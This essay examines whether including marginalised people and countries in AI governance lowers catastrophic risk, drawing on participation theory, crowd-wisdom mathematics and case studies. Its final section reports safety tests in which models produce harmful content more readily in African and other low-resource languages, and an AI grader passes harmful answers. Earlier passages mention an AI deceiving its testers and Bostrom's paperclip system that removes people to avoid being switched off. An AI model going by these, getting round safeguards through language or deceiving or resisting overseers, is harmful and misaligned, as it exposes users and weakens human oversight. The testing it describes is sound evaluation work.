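# Does including marginalised voices in AI governance reduce catastrophic risk, and how should inclusion be weighed against speed?

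## What does the question mean, and who takes part in AI governance now?

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, standards and company rules on how people build and use artificial intelligence, along with the institutions that make them. A parliament takes part when it passes an AI act, and so does a company when it writes a policy on when to hold back a dangerous model. Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies build these, most of them in the United States and China, and the rest of the world mainly uses what they sell.

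Some argue that AI rules would do more to prevent a catastrophe if the people and countries now outside the process helped to make them. A competing argument is that including them takes time, and that AI develops too fast to allow it. Testing either claim requires first defining the kind of catastrophe, which people are missing, and how much say they would have in decisions.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

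Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or the collapse of major institutions. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways such harm could happen. The paper is about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers, but the distinction applies equally well to lesser catastrophes.

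Decisive risk is the risk of one abrupt event. The standard illustration, which Kasirzadeh takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has no malice towards people, but it has a reason to get rid of them because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain usable material. The example assumes that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gathering resources.

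Accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, none of them catastrophic alone, which weaken a society until a further shock makes it collapse. Kasirzadeh's example is an imagined 2040 that she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", named for its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake media have made public argument nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The harms also worsen one another. For example, when governments watch their citizens more closely, they provoke resistance and respond to it with more surveillance.

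Both stories are thought experiments, so they show how a catastrophe could unfold but not how likely it is. Kasirzadeh also does not say how much damage would bring a society to the threshold in the accumulative story, and without that, nearly any social harm can count as a step towards collapse. The distinction still matters for whom to include. If the danger is mostly accumulative, people subject to a biased welfare algorithm already live with part of it and may know things about it that others don't. If it is mostly decisive, a handful of technical decisions inside a few companies may settle the outcome, and it is less obvious what including more people would add.

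### Three meanings of "marginalised"

Marginalised groups are people or countries that are affected by AI decisions but have little power over them. Writers on the subject shift between at least three versions of this definition.

Some people use "marginalised voices" to mean states with little AI industry. These states are usually called the Global South, the UN's class of developing economies in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Others prefer "Global Majority", including Okolo and Raji (2026) in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. Neither label tracks power over AI very well. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how 135 countries and jurisdictions govern AI, counts both China and Singapore as Global South, even though China is one of the two leading AI powers.

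Others use "marginalised" to mean disadvantaged groups within any country, including rich ones. In *A new writing series*, a Brookings Institution essay on AI safety, Okolo (2025) points to Black, Latinx, Indigenous, disabled, LGBTQ and poorer people in wealthy Western countries. She argues that AI systems in health care, education, finance, social benefits and employment disproportionately harm these groups.

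"Marginalised" can also describe workers and communities whom AI harms directly, wherever they live, such as people who label training data or moderate violent content, or those whose water supply a data centre draws on. Labellers and moderators have reported low pay, traumatic material and punishing targets, according to Adams and colleagues, who found AI-related labour protections in only 39 countries. In Africa, where a lot of this outsourced work is done, 5% of countries had such protections.

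Including one of these groups in AI governance may not help another. In 35 of the 135 countries, Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that the government itself used AI in ways they class as an unacceptable risk, a category that includes mass facial recognition, social scoring and AI weapons. Those countries include Myanmar, Uganda, Britain and the United States. Such a government can gain a place in treaty talks without any benefit to the people it watches.

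### From hearing about a decision to vetoing it

Inclusion also comes in degrees, usually measured on the scale from Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein had advised Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, where she saw officials describe almost any contact with residents as participation. Her ladder sorts these practices into eight rungs by how much power the residents actually got.

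On the bottom two rungs of Arnstein's ladder, manipulation and therapy, residents participate in name only. Officials put them on rubber-stamp committees or try to cure them of their supposed failings. Informing and consultation let people hear and be heard, but don't ensure that anyone will act on what they say. Placation gives them a few seats or an advisory role while officials keep the right to decide. Arnstein calls these three rungs tokenism. Real power begins with partnership, where residents can bargain. It increases with delegated power and citizen control, where they hold most of the seats or run the programme themselves. A veto, which lets a group stop a decision outright, belongs somewhere among these top three rungs.

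In debates about AI, inclusion normally means consultation or some stronger form of participation. For example, the European Union consulted on its draft Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in late 2024 and received almost 430 submissions from industry, academia and civil society. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, says these submissions shaped the text and its monitoring plan. Companies and campaigners contributed through the same process, so it is unclear whose submissions had that influence.

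Two consultations that Arnstein describes show that a position on her ladder is at best a rough guide to influence. In New Haven, officials held a large public meeting on a plan that residents had no part in drafting. They asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, which one observer likened to asking who favours motherhood, and the plan did not change. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents who overpaid at local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to drop the classes and set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein herself called the ladder a simplification, acknowledging that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc and that the real world might need 150 rungs.

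### Who takes part now

Within countries, the fullest current figures come from Adams and colleagues, whose data cover 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025. Of these, 73 had adopted a national AI policy. Governments consulted civil society organisations, such as rights groups and charities, when drafting 37 of these policies, and 25 of the policies provide for such groups to have a continuing role. In 36 countries (27%), civil society had a working mechanism for taking part in AI governance, such as a seat on an oversight body or a role in auditing government systems. A later chapter of the same publication gives that number as 40, still under a third of the countries, without explaining the difference.

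These figures count channels but don't measure whether anyone changed a decision by using one. Civil society organisations are also only a stand-in for the people they say they represent. The survey covers governments but not companies, which make many of the decisions about frontier AI.

The best-known count of which countries take part in international AI governance is already dated. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, looked at seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, from the OECD's 2019 principles to the 2024 Seoul summit declaration. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none. Those 118 were 48 of 54 countries in Africa, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of 23 in Eastern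 Europe and none of the 29 in the Western group. The report deliberately left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, so its count measures exclusion from initiatives with selective membership, not from all AI diplomacy.

Formal membership has widened since. More than 90 countries, including China and the United States, signed the declaration of the 2026 summit in New Delhi. Yet Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* describes such summits as closer to trade shows than to working negotiations, with little room for anyone but states and companies to shape the outcome. The ITU judged in 2025 that over 100 countries still had no meaningful voice, even though India and the African Union had been active in that year's Paris summit. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* records that civil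 society groups were still asking for meaningful participation at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

Countries can also help shape an agreement without signing it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on the subject, but by July 2025 no Global Majority country had signed it, according to Okolo and Raji. They argue that inclusion should mean helping to originate agreements, and that an invitation to sign a finished text falls well short. By that standard, many signatures are weak evidence of inclusion.

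### How inclusion could lower the risk, or raise it

Inclusion helps to prevent catastrophe only if it changes a decision and the changed decision lowers the risk. The New Haven meeting did not meet the first condition. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence found that the agendas of the major initiatives neglected topics including AI in armed conflict, discrimination and access to computing power. Even if the excluded states got all of these topics discussed and acted on, the second condition might be met for only some of them. Rules on military AI could bear directly on mass death. Wider access to computing power would be fairer, but it might leave catastrophic risk unchanged, or raise it if more actors could then build dangerous systems.

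Advocates propose four ways inclusion might reduce catastrophic risk. One is better judgement. The UN body expects diverse views, including those of states that disagree with one another, to help anticipate threats, and Okolo argues that a narrowly Western idea of safety misses crucial insights. Another is wider compliance. The UN body argues that any red line for AI will be enforceable only if states everywhere accept it and someone monitors them. However, it also notes that a given AI system gets cheaper over time while the most advanced systems get more expensive. If only a few states can host the most advanced systems, a deal among them might cover the worst dangers for a while.

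Inclusion might also work as a check on power. Okolo and Raji describe companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu setting de facto standards that everyone else has to follow. People outside these companies might block a reckless choice that people inside them have reasons to make. To do so, they would need decision-making power near the top of Arnstein's ladder, because a group that can only submit comments cannot block anything.

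Finally, inclusion might reduce catastrophic risk by changing priorities. Newcomers may care about harms that the present rule-makers neglect, and on the accumulative view those harms are part of the catastrophe. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes a dispute over these priorities. Researchers who work on present harms say that the field concerned with human extinction is too uniform in background to see its own blind spots. Their opponents answer that attending only to present harms is futile when uncontrollable AI is on the way. If the opponents are right, new priorities could raise the risk by diverting effort from uncontrollable AI. The conflict may be milder in practice, since Bristow and colleagues find that the two camps support many of the same policy proposals.

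The counterargument to all four routes is that inclusion causes delay. More participants take longer to agree, and in the meantime developers work under the interim default, which is whatever they are allowed to do while a rule is being negotiated. Delay prolongs exposure to risk if that default is permissive, but does much less harm if it is strict. Concern about delay makes small-group forums appealing, meaning negotiations among a few states or firms, such as the G7. Even the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence calls selectivity "understandable at an early stage". But it doubts that letting others sign on later can bring in the rest of the world as fast as the technology spreads, so starting small may only move the delay to a later stage.

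### What fairness asks

One argument for inclusion doesn't depend on whether it reduces catastrophic risk. Decisions about AI affect people who never agreed to them, and people should have a say in what others impose on them. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* quotes a UN press release warning that the impacts of AI could fall on most people "without their having any say". Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *Why the UN AI Panel Must Include Marginalized Voices*, makes the same point about Indigenous and other vulnerable communities, and contrasts the people with the most resources, who now make the rules, with those who have the most at stake.

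The fairness argument is about what is right, so evidence about risk can neither prove nor refute it. Someone who accepts it will want inclusion even if all four routes fail, and can fairly ask those who plead urgency to show that the urgency is real. But almost everyone alive has some stake in frontier AI, so the principle alone does not settle who should take part in which forum, or on which rung. One could also hold that fairness requires protecting people from harm and depends less on who writes the protections. A farmer in Kenya who has a claim to a say in the rules also has a claim to be safe from a disaster that quicker rules might have prevented, and the fairness argument does not rank those two claims.

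## Do more varied groups judge danger better than experts alone?

The argument that inclusion improves judgement is older than AI. Landemore (2012) traces the idea that many heads are better than one back to Aristotle in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*. Its modern defenders rely on two mathematical results about groups and a philosophical argument that people with little power notice things that more powerful people miss.

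### Averaging estimates of a risk

Suppose that several people each estimate a risk and take the average as the group's estimate. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, gives an exact formula for how wrong the group will be:

squared error of the group = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

The variance is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the group's average, so it measures how much they disagree. If the n members estimate s₁ to sₙ, their average is c and the truth is θ, the formula is

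(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − c)².

The proof is to split each member's error into two parts, sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ), then square both sides and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because the members' differences from their average add up to zero, which leaves the variance plus the group's squared error.

Page's example uses seven experts' forecasts for the 2005 American football draft. Their average squared error was 137.3 and the variance of their forecasts was 102.9, so the group's squared error was the difference, 34.4. The best forecaster's squared error was 75. Page notes that a group won't always beat its best member, but its squared error can never exceed its members' average.

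Suppose three experts put the chance of some disaster at 2%, 3% and 4%, and an outsider joins who puts it at 20%. The table shows what happens if the true risk is 10%, and if it is 3%.

| True risk | Estimates (%) | Average squared error of members | Variance | Squared error of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2, 3, 4 | 49.7 | 0.7 | 49.0 |
| 10% | 2, 3, 4, 20 | 62.3 | 54.7 | 7.6 |
| 3% | 2, 3, 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
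| 3% | 2, 3, 4, 20 | 72.8 | 54.7 | 18.1 |

If the true risk is 10%, the outsider's estimate is further from the truth than any expert's, but including it still makes the group much more accurate. The experts' estimates are all too low, and the outsider's, which is far too high, raises the average from 3% to 7.25%. If the true risk is 3%, the experts' average is already correct and including the outsider makes it worse. Including the outsider improves the average if the true risk is above about 5.1%, halfway between the two averages, and worsens it if the risk is lower.

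So variety helps when the experts share an error and the newcomer doesn't, but disagreement alone isn't enough. An outsider who said 1% would also have disagreed with the experts, but would have lowered the average to 2.5%, further from the true figure of 10%.

Page goes further, concluding that diversity matters as much as individual accuracy. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that nobody can raise one while holding the other fixed, because both are calculated from the same estimates. The table supports his objection, since the variance rises by the same amount in both cases but the group becomes more accurate in one and less accurate in the other. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* makes the same criticism and adds that greater variance may come with enough extra individual error to cancel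 the benefit.

We therefore need experiments to find out whether real people's errors differ in a useful way. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports three studies that compared crowds of people judging by intuition, crowds judging by analysis, and mixtures of the two. The mixed crowds were the most accurate. In the third study, they were the most accurate even though the intuitive judges were individually worse than the analytical ones, as in the example of the outsider. In the first two studies, the researchers also found that the errors of an intuitive and an analytical judge were less correlated than those of two judges of the same type.

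A different experiment suggests that variety can also make people check one another more. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* describes work by Levine and colleagues, who had people in South East Asia and North America trade in an artificial property market, in groups that were either ethnically mixed or not. Every trader had all the information needed to price the properties. Prices in the mixed markets fitted the true values 58% better, according to *Hidden figures*, and traders there were less willing to accept inflated offers. No one had special knowledge to contribute, so the gain seems to have come from people trusting the crowd less. A market in which the true price is known is very different from a panel on AI risk, but over-trust among people of similar background could affect either.

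### Does diversity beat ability?

Besides averaging their estimates, committee members can build on each other's proposals. Lu Hong and Scott Page modelled this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), the source of the slogan "diversity trumps ability".

The result first came from a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues later repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They used a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height between 1 and 100 that represented the quality of an answer. Each problem solver followed a rule made of three numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with the rule 3, 7, 12 checked the point three steps ahead and moved there if it was higher, then did the same with seven steps and then twelve, and repeated the cycle until none of the three led to a higher point.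 In a group, the next solver started where the last one got stuck.

Nine solvers picked at random reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the nine who did best on their own. The random group did better in 97.6% of 1,000 trials. The top solvers tended to share the same numbers, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page then proved a theorem to explain this. Page gives four conditions for it:

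- The problem is hard enough that no single person always finds the best answer.
- Everyone has some relevant skill.
- For any answer short of the best, somebody can find an improvement.
- The groups are reasonably large, and their members come from a large pool.

Under these conditions, according to Page, a random group almost always beats a group of the best individuals.

The formal proof needs a good deal more, and Romaniega lists every assumption. All the solvers must rank the possible answers in the same way, and there must be exactly one best answer and one best solver. No solver may make an answer worse. They work in turn until none of them can improve the result, so they always end in agreement. There must also be an unlimited supply of identical copies of each solver, and several copies working together must do no better than one. Under these assumptions, with probability one, there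 are numbers N₁ and N such that N₁ solvers chosen at random outperform the best N₁ out of N solvers chosen at random.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that these assumptions leave almost nothing to prove. Her example uses six solvers and a die. Fifty rolls, each picking one solver, will almost certainly produce a group that contains all six. Rolling 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty solvers will almost certainly produce fifty copies of the single best one, and this group acts like one person. The first group does better because the theorem assumes that all six together always find the best answer and that any one solver sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares everybody with the best individual, which doesn't help an employer who has to choose twenty people out of a thousand.

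Thompson also found that the theorem was false as first published, because it lacked the necessary assumption that no two answers are equally good. She reran the simulation with groups that were as diverse as possible on Hong and Page's own measure. These groups did worse than the median random group, so she attributed the original result to randomness.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* defends the theorem and dismisses her criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, though it values what she says about randomness. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends diversity as the explanation and calls for more clarity about how to measure it. Grim and colleagues tested this explanation by building groups whose members' numbers covered as much of the available range as possible. These groups did significantly better than random ones. That seems a good answer to the point about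 randomness, but it doesn't address the complaint that the theorem is trivial.

Grim and colleagues also found a more serious limit: on a random landscape, success on one problem does not predict success on the next, so the "best" solvers are merely lucky. Real experts can apply their skill to similar problems. When the researchers made the landscape smoother, so that nearby answers had similar quality, skill began to carry over, and beyond a certain smoothness groups of top performers beat random groups. The top performers' lead was small (0.760 against 0.756 in one setting), and random groups pulled ahead again when solvers had a wider range of numbers to draw on. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from another replication that such models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

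Landemore built a case for democracy on the theorem. She argues that political debate is a form of problem-solving and majority voting a form of prediction, and that variety in how people think helps with both. The easiest way to get this variety, in her view, is to include more people, even if the average member becomes somewhat less able. She calls this "numbers trump ability", and infers that choosing representatives by lottery could work better than electing them. She illustrates her argument with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one doubtful juror starts a discussion that saves the jury from a wrong verdict. She accepts that the argument fails where people share a prejudice, because majority rule then amplifies the mistake.

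Romaniega's main objection is that newcomers can make a decision worse, which the theorem assumes cannot happen. He constructs a rival theorem in which members can disagree and reach deadlock. In it, one bad move by one member of the diverse group is enough for the abler, more uniform group to outperform it. He offers this to show how much the conclusion depends on the starting assumptions, not as a fact about society.

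The assumption that everyone ranks answers alike is at least as hard to accept for AI. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that even scientists with the same evidence may disagree about which approach is better. Bristow and colleagues describe a dispute in AI governance that is largely about which dangers deserve attention. A person who cares most about surveillance is working on a different problem from runaway AI, rather than stuck on a poor answer to it, so having people take turns improving an answer won't produce agreement.

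### Does being affected make someone an expert?

These results don't concern marginalised people as such. Page separates cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people think about a problem, from differences of race, gender or age. He thinks the two often go together, because people's experiences partly shape how they approach problems. But he says only relevant differences help. Someone trying to make a car more efficient gains from a colleague who thinks about the weight of its parts, but probably not from one who thinks about their colour. A panel of computer scientists could get plenty of cognitive diversity by adding an epidemiologist and a retired submarine commander.

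Standpoint theory holds that people's social position affects what they can know, and that people low in a hierarchy have an advantage on some questions about how it works. Feminist scholars including Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and Patricia Hill Collins developed it, mostly from the 1980s onwards, by adapting Marx's idea that workers are better placed than owners to understand capitalism. Collins wrote about Black women employed as domestic servants in white American homes. Besides knowing their own communities, these women had to understand their employers' habits and moods to keep their jobs, whereas their employers had no such need to understand them.

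Most standpoint theorists think that people have to work this knowledge out, usually together, by comparing experiences and asking what caused them, rather than gaining it automatically from their social position.

The main objection is that no social position comes with a definite body of knowledge, and people in the same position disagree with one another. Poor people may learn from experience how a benefits office treats claimants, but poverty may also deprive them of the schooling or records they would need to work out why. If a theorist replies that only those who have reflected properly on their experience have the standpoint, somebody must decide who has done so, and may be tempted to choose people they agree with. The philosopher Alison Wylie has defended a more modest version, in which whether a given position helps with a given problem must be judged case by case. This version avoids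 the objection, but it no longer gives a general reason to expect better judgement from marginalised people. Anyone who expects it in a particular case has to explain what those people know and how they learned it.

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans define expertise by what people can do, whether or not they have a qualification. Someone with contributory expertise can add to the work of a field, and someone with interactional expertise can talk competently with its practitioners without being able to do the work. Either kind may come from formal training or long experience. They therefore dislike the phrase "lay expert", because a person who has learned a subject by practising it for thirty years is an expert even without a certificate, and belongs in technical discussions for that reason.

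Being affected by a decision is a different qualification, which on their account entitles people to a say in the political part, such as how much risk to accept, but gives them no special authority on technical questions. A nurse who has used an automated triage system for years may know better than its designers how wards actually use it, while a patient in the same hospital has as much at stake but may know nothing about the system.

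Brian Wynne, whose research Collins and Evans had drawn on, objected that experts usually decide what the technical question is. If officials ask only whether a dose of radiation is below some limit, farmers who doubt that the limit will work on their land never get to challenge it. This is a fair objection, and a reason to give affected people a role in setting the questions, but it doesn't show that they will answer technical questions better.

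### Cumbrian sheep farmers after Chernobyl

Wynne's best-known research is about hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In early May 1986, heavy rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on their land. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas and said the ban would last about three weeks. Its scientists expected the soil to lock up the caesium quickly, so that it would stop passing into the grass and then the sheep.

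They had based this prediction on how caesium behaves in clay soils. The Cumbrian hills have acidic, peaty soils, in which caesium stays available to plants, and the contamination did not fall as predicted. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. It lifted the last restrictions in Britain in 2012, twenty-six years after the accident.

The farmers saw other mistakes at the time. In one experiment, scientists spread a clay mineral on fenced plots to test whether it would absorb the caesium. Farmers told the scientists that hill sheep are used to roaming and lose condition in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason. Officials advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, apparently unaware that the farms had little of it and needed it for the winter. Another suggestion was to feed the sheep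 straw, which farmers said the animals would not eat.

Many farmers also suspected that some of the contamination came from the nearby nuclear site at Sellafield, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists at first insisted that it had come from Chernobyl, but later accepted that about half of it was older, from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

In Collins and Evans's terms, the farmers had expertise in hill farming that the scientists needed and lacked. This case is about the strongest evidence there is for the value of experience. Yet the farmers did not know how caesium behaves in peat, and scientists' measurements exposed the error in the forecast. If officials had listened to the farmers from the start, they would have managed the contamination better, but they would probably still have predicted three weeks. In terms of Page's formula, the scientists shared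 an error, and the farmers had no competing estimate to correct it. A soil scientist who had studied upland peat might have had one.

### Residents' warnings before the Grenfell Tower fire

In June 2017 a fire killed 72 people in Grenfell Tower, a block of social housing in west London. In the years before the fire, residents had complained repeatedly about the organisation that managed the building for the council, raising problems such as access for fire engines, exposed gas pipes and poor refurbishment work. In November 2016 the Grenfell Action Group predicted on its residents' blog that only a catastrophe would expose the landlord's incompetence.

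The public inquiry into the fire supported much of what they had said about the management. Its final report, in 2024, found that the managing organisation had handled fire safety poorly and let its relations with residents break down into distrust and hostility. Managers had come to see some of the residents who complained most as troublemakers. The inquiry also found that the doors of many flats failed to close by themselves, which let smoke spread.

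But the inquiry traced the fire's rapid spread mainly to new cladding panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The residents' warnings had mostly been about other things, and the people who knew about the panels were specialists. The inquiry found that the manufacturer had deliberately concealed how dangerous the panels were, and that the government had known of the risk for years, including from a 2001 test whose results it did not publish.

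The people who had the missing knowledge kept it back, so more knowledge from residents would not have filled that gap. But the residents had noticed that their landlord did not respond to reports of danger. A regulator could have treated that as a reason to inspect the building thoroughly, and might have found the panels. Instead, the residents' complaints reached people who were free to ignore them, which puts the residents on the middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder at best.

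Both cases are famous because something went wrong and the people with less power turned out to have a point, so we can't use them to judge how often such people are right. Tenants in many buildings warn of disasters that never happen, and no inquiry counts those warnings.

### Evidence from environmental decisions

Finding out how participation works in general requires a large set of decisions that includes failures and ordinary cases. Jens Newig's research group at Leuphana University in Germany has assembled one from published case studies of environmental decisions, such as plans, permits and negotiated agreements.

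In *The Environmental Performance of Participatory and Collaborative Governance*, Newig, Challies and colleagues (2017) identify 19 mechanisms through which participation could affect environmental results, some of which work in opposite directions. Opening a process may bring in environmental groups that officials had excluded, but it may also bring in their opponents, who often have more money and staff and can more easily attend meetings during working hours. They separate three aspects of participation that can vary independently: which groups take part, how intensively they communicate, and how much power they have over the decision. For example, a referendum gives people a great deal of power but involves almost no discussion.

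*Environmental governance* (Newig and Fritsch, 2009), an early study, covered 47 cases in North America and Western Europe. It found that the result depended mostly on what the people involved already wanted. People who cared about the environment produced decisions that protected it. Talking face to face also seemed to help.

By 2019, Jager, Challies and colleagues had 307 cases from 23 Western democracies. *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?*, their conference paper that year, reported high correlations between several features of participation and stronger environmental decisions, but these largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for the goals of the public authority in charge. Authorities that wanted strong protection also tended to run more participatory processes, so much of the apparent benefit of participation came from the authority's own aims.

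Giving participants influence over the decision was still associated with stronger results, as was deliberation, but simpler forms of communication were not. Citizen participation made no significant difference to nature conservation but did improve decisions about environmental health. Groups that wanted to exploit a resource weakened conservation when they took part.

The team published its full analysis in 2023, using 305 decisions from 22 Western democracies. This time all three aspects of participation affected how strongly the decision protected the environment, even after the researchers controlled for the authority's goals. Power over the decision was the most stable predictor. More intensive communication was associated with stronger conservation measures but not with stronger protection of human health. Participants' own environmental views again mattered a great deal, though how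 much varied with the context.

The 2023 results are more favourable to participation than those in the conference paper, and they come from the finished analysis. Still, the results changed between two versions that used nearly the same cases, which suggests that the weaker effects depend on how one models the authority's intentions. The effect of power appears in both versions, so it deserves more confidence. It is also the hardest to reconcile with most AI governance, where inclusion usually means consultation.

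These decisions were not part of an experiment. Officials chose how much power to share, and they may have shared more where they expected agreement. A measure of their goals would not fully capture that expectation. Researchers could include only decisions that someone had found interesting enough to write up, all of them in Western democracies. The results also cover only what a plan or permit requires on paper, and a strict plan may fail in practice.

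A stronger environmental standard doesn't show that participants judged the danger more accurately, because people who want more protection will push for it whether or not they understand the risk better than the officials. In *Learning in participatory environmental governance*, Newig, Jager and colleagues (2019) expected processes in which people learned more to produce better environmental outcomes. When they accounted for the process and its context, none of their measures of learning had a significant effect. The data therefore give little support to the idea that participation improved the group's judgement. It may instead have worked in these cases by changing whose wishes counted, which belongs to the argument about priorities and power.

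### Dangers that nobody has experienced

Farmers could draw on their experience with sheep, and tenants on their experience with their landlord, but no one has lived through an AI catastrophe. Experience-based expertise therefore appears to have no basis here, especially for judging the risk of a sudden loss of control over a very capable system.

The specialists have a similar problem. Grim and colleagues count people as experts only if their skill carries over to new questions, and no one has a record of correct forecasts about events that have never occurred. Specialists can understand how a disaster would happen without having seen one, as a chemist can know that a mixture will explode, but they get no feedback on their estimates of how likely the disaster is. If they also trained in the same few places and read the same papers, they are more likely to share an error than weather forecasters,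 who find out the next day whether they were right.

Page's formula helps show when including an outsider reduces error. If the true risk is equally likely to be 3% or 10%, the three experts who average 3% have an expected squared error of 24.5. Adding the outsider who says 20% lowers it to about 12.8. Including the outsider reduces the expected error as long as the chance that the true risk is 10% is above roughly 30%. So showing that the experts are individually better than the newcomers is not enough to justify relying on experts alone. One also has to be fairly confident that the experts are not all wrong in the same direction.

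However, nothing in the calculation requires the outsider to be marginalised, or even to know anything. The group would get the same result if the experts distrusted themselves enough to raise their own average to 7.25%. A sceptic from another technical field would also do as well. And if the experts are more likely to be too alarmed than not alarmed enough, the group needs someone who gives a lower estimate.

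The Cumbrian case suggests more specifically that people with no experience of a new danger can still contribute knowledge of the setting it would affect. The farmers had never dealt with fallout, but they knew the hills well. Similarly, staff at a rural clinic know what stops working when the network goes down, whatever the cause. Someone who lives under a corrupt police force can say which safeguards on a surveillance system officers will ignore. This knowledge matters most for accumulative risk, where the catastrophe develops through institutions that people already use, and for limiting the damage after a sudden event. There is no reason to expect people who bear the effects of AI to be better at judging whether an AI system is deceiving its testers, because that is a question about the system itself.

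## Have people at the margins found AI dangers that developers missed?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with fraud or weapons, and many add filters that screen questions and answers. They do most of this work, and most of the testing, in English, so people who use the same models in Somali or Wolof can run into failures the developers have never seen.

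### Safeguards outside the major languages

In 2023 several research groups found that leading models answered more harmful requests in languages with little text online than in English. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026), which summarises the early findings, attributes this to safety filters built mainly for English. Models are also trained on very little text in some languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that Russian made up 13.3% of FineWeb2, a public collection of more than four billion non-English web documents, while all African languages together made up less than 0.5%.

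One of the 2023 groups worked at Brown University in the United States, so its members were outside the AI companies but hardly marginalised. Much of the newer work comes from people who speak the languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared how safely AI models respond in ten African languages and in English. Many of the team belong to Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. They had an AI model write safe and harmful requests set in particular African countries, and native speakers labelled the requests and checked the translations. Another model then scored the safety of each tested model's responses out of 100. The table gives some of the results.

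| Model | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 |

The gap has nearly closed for the best of these models but is still wide for the last three, which are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The model used for scoring came from the same company as the top-ranked model and may have favoured it, but that wouldn't explain why the other models did so much worse in African languages.

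These scores are hard to interpret because a model that barely speaks a language may give useless answers to any request, harmful or not. Azime and colleagues found that weaker models often gave garbled or incomplete answers, which a careless tester would count as refusals. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) reports that four older open-weight models refused 83% to 100% of harmful requests in English but only 5% to 60% in Somali, with 100 requests in each language. Some of the answers that weren't refusals may have been useless to a criminal, so counting them all as harmful could be the opposite mistake. *LSR* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemini 2.5 Flash in four West African languages, but it used only 14 requests per language, so one answer changes the refusal rate by about seven percentage points.

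Some models, however, are less safe in English than in languages with little online text. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found this in 22 of 61 model configurations, meaning models run at different settings, after collecting 1.9 million responses in ten languages. Sixteen of the 22 were versions of Grok, so the finding is largely about one company's models. Grok might have seemed safer in other languages only because it misunderstood the requests, but the researchers found that this explained very little of the difference. Still, the results show that nobody can assume which language a model is least safe in without testing.

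Governments have begun to run such tests together. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), AI safety institutes and other official bodies from Singapore, Kenya, Japan, Britain and elsewhere tested two older open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Safety in every language was within about 10% to 15% of the English result. The models were weakest at resisting deliberate attempts to get round their safeguards, especially outside English. On privacy, however, they did worse in English than in some other languages.

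Native speakers also checked the AI model that graded the answers. They disagreed with it in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15% of Telugu ones, most often because an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The grader tended to pass such answers, so a developer who relied on the grader would have missed failures that native speakers caught.

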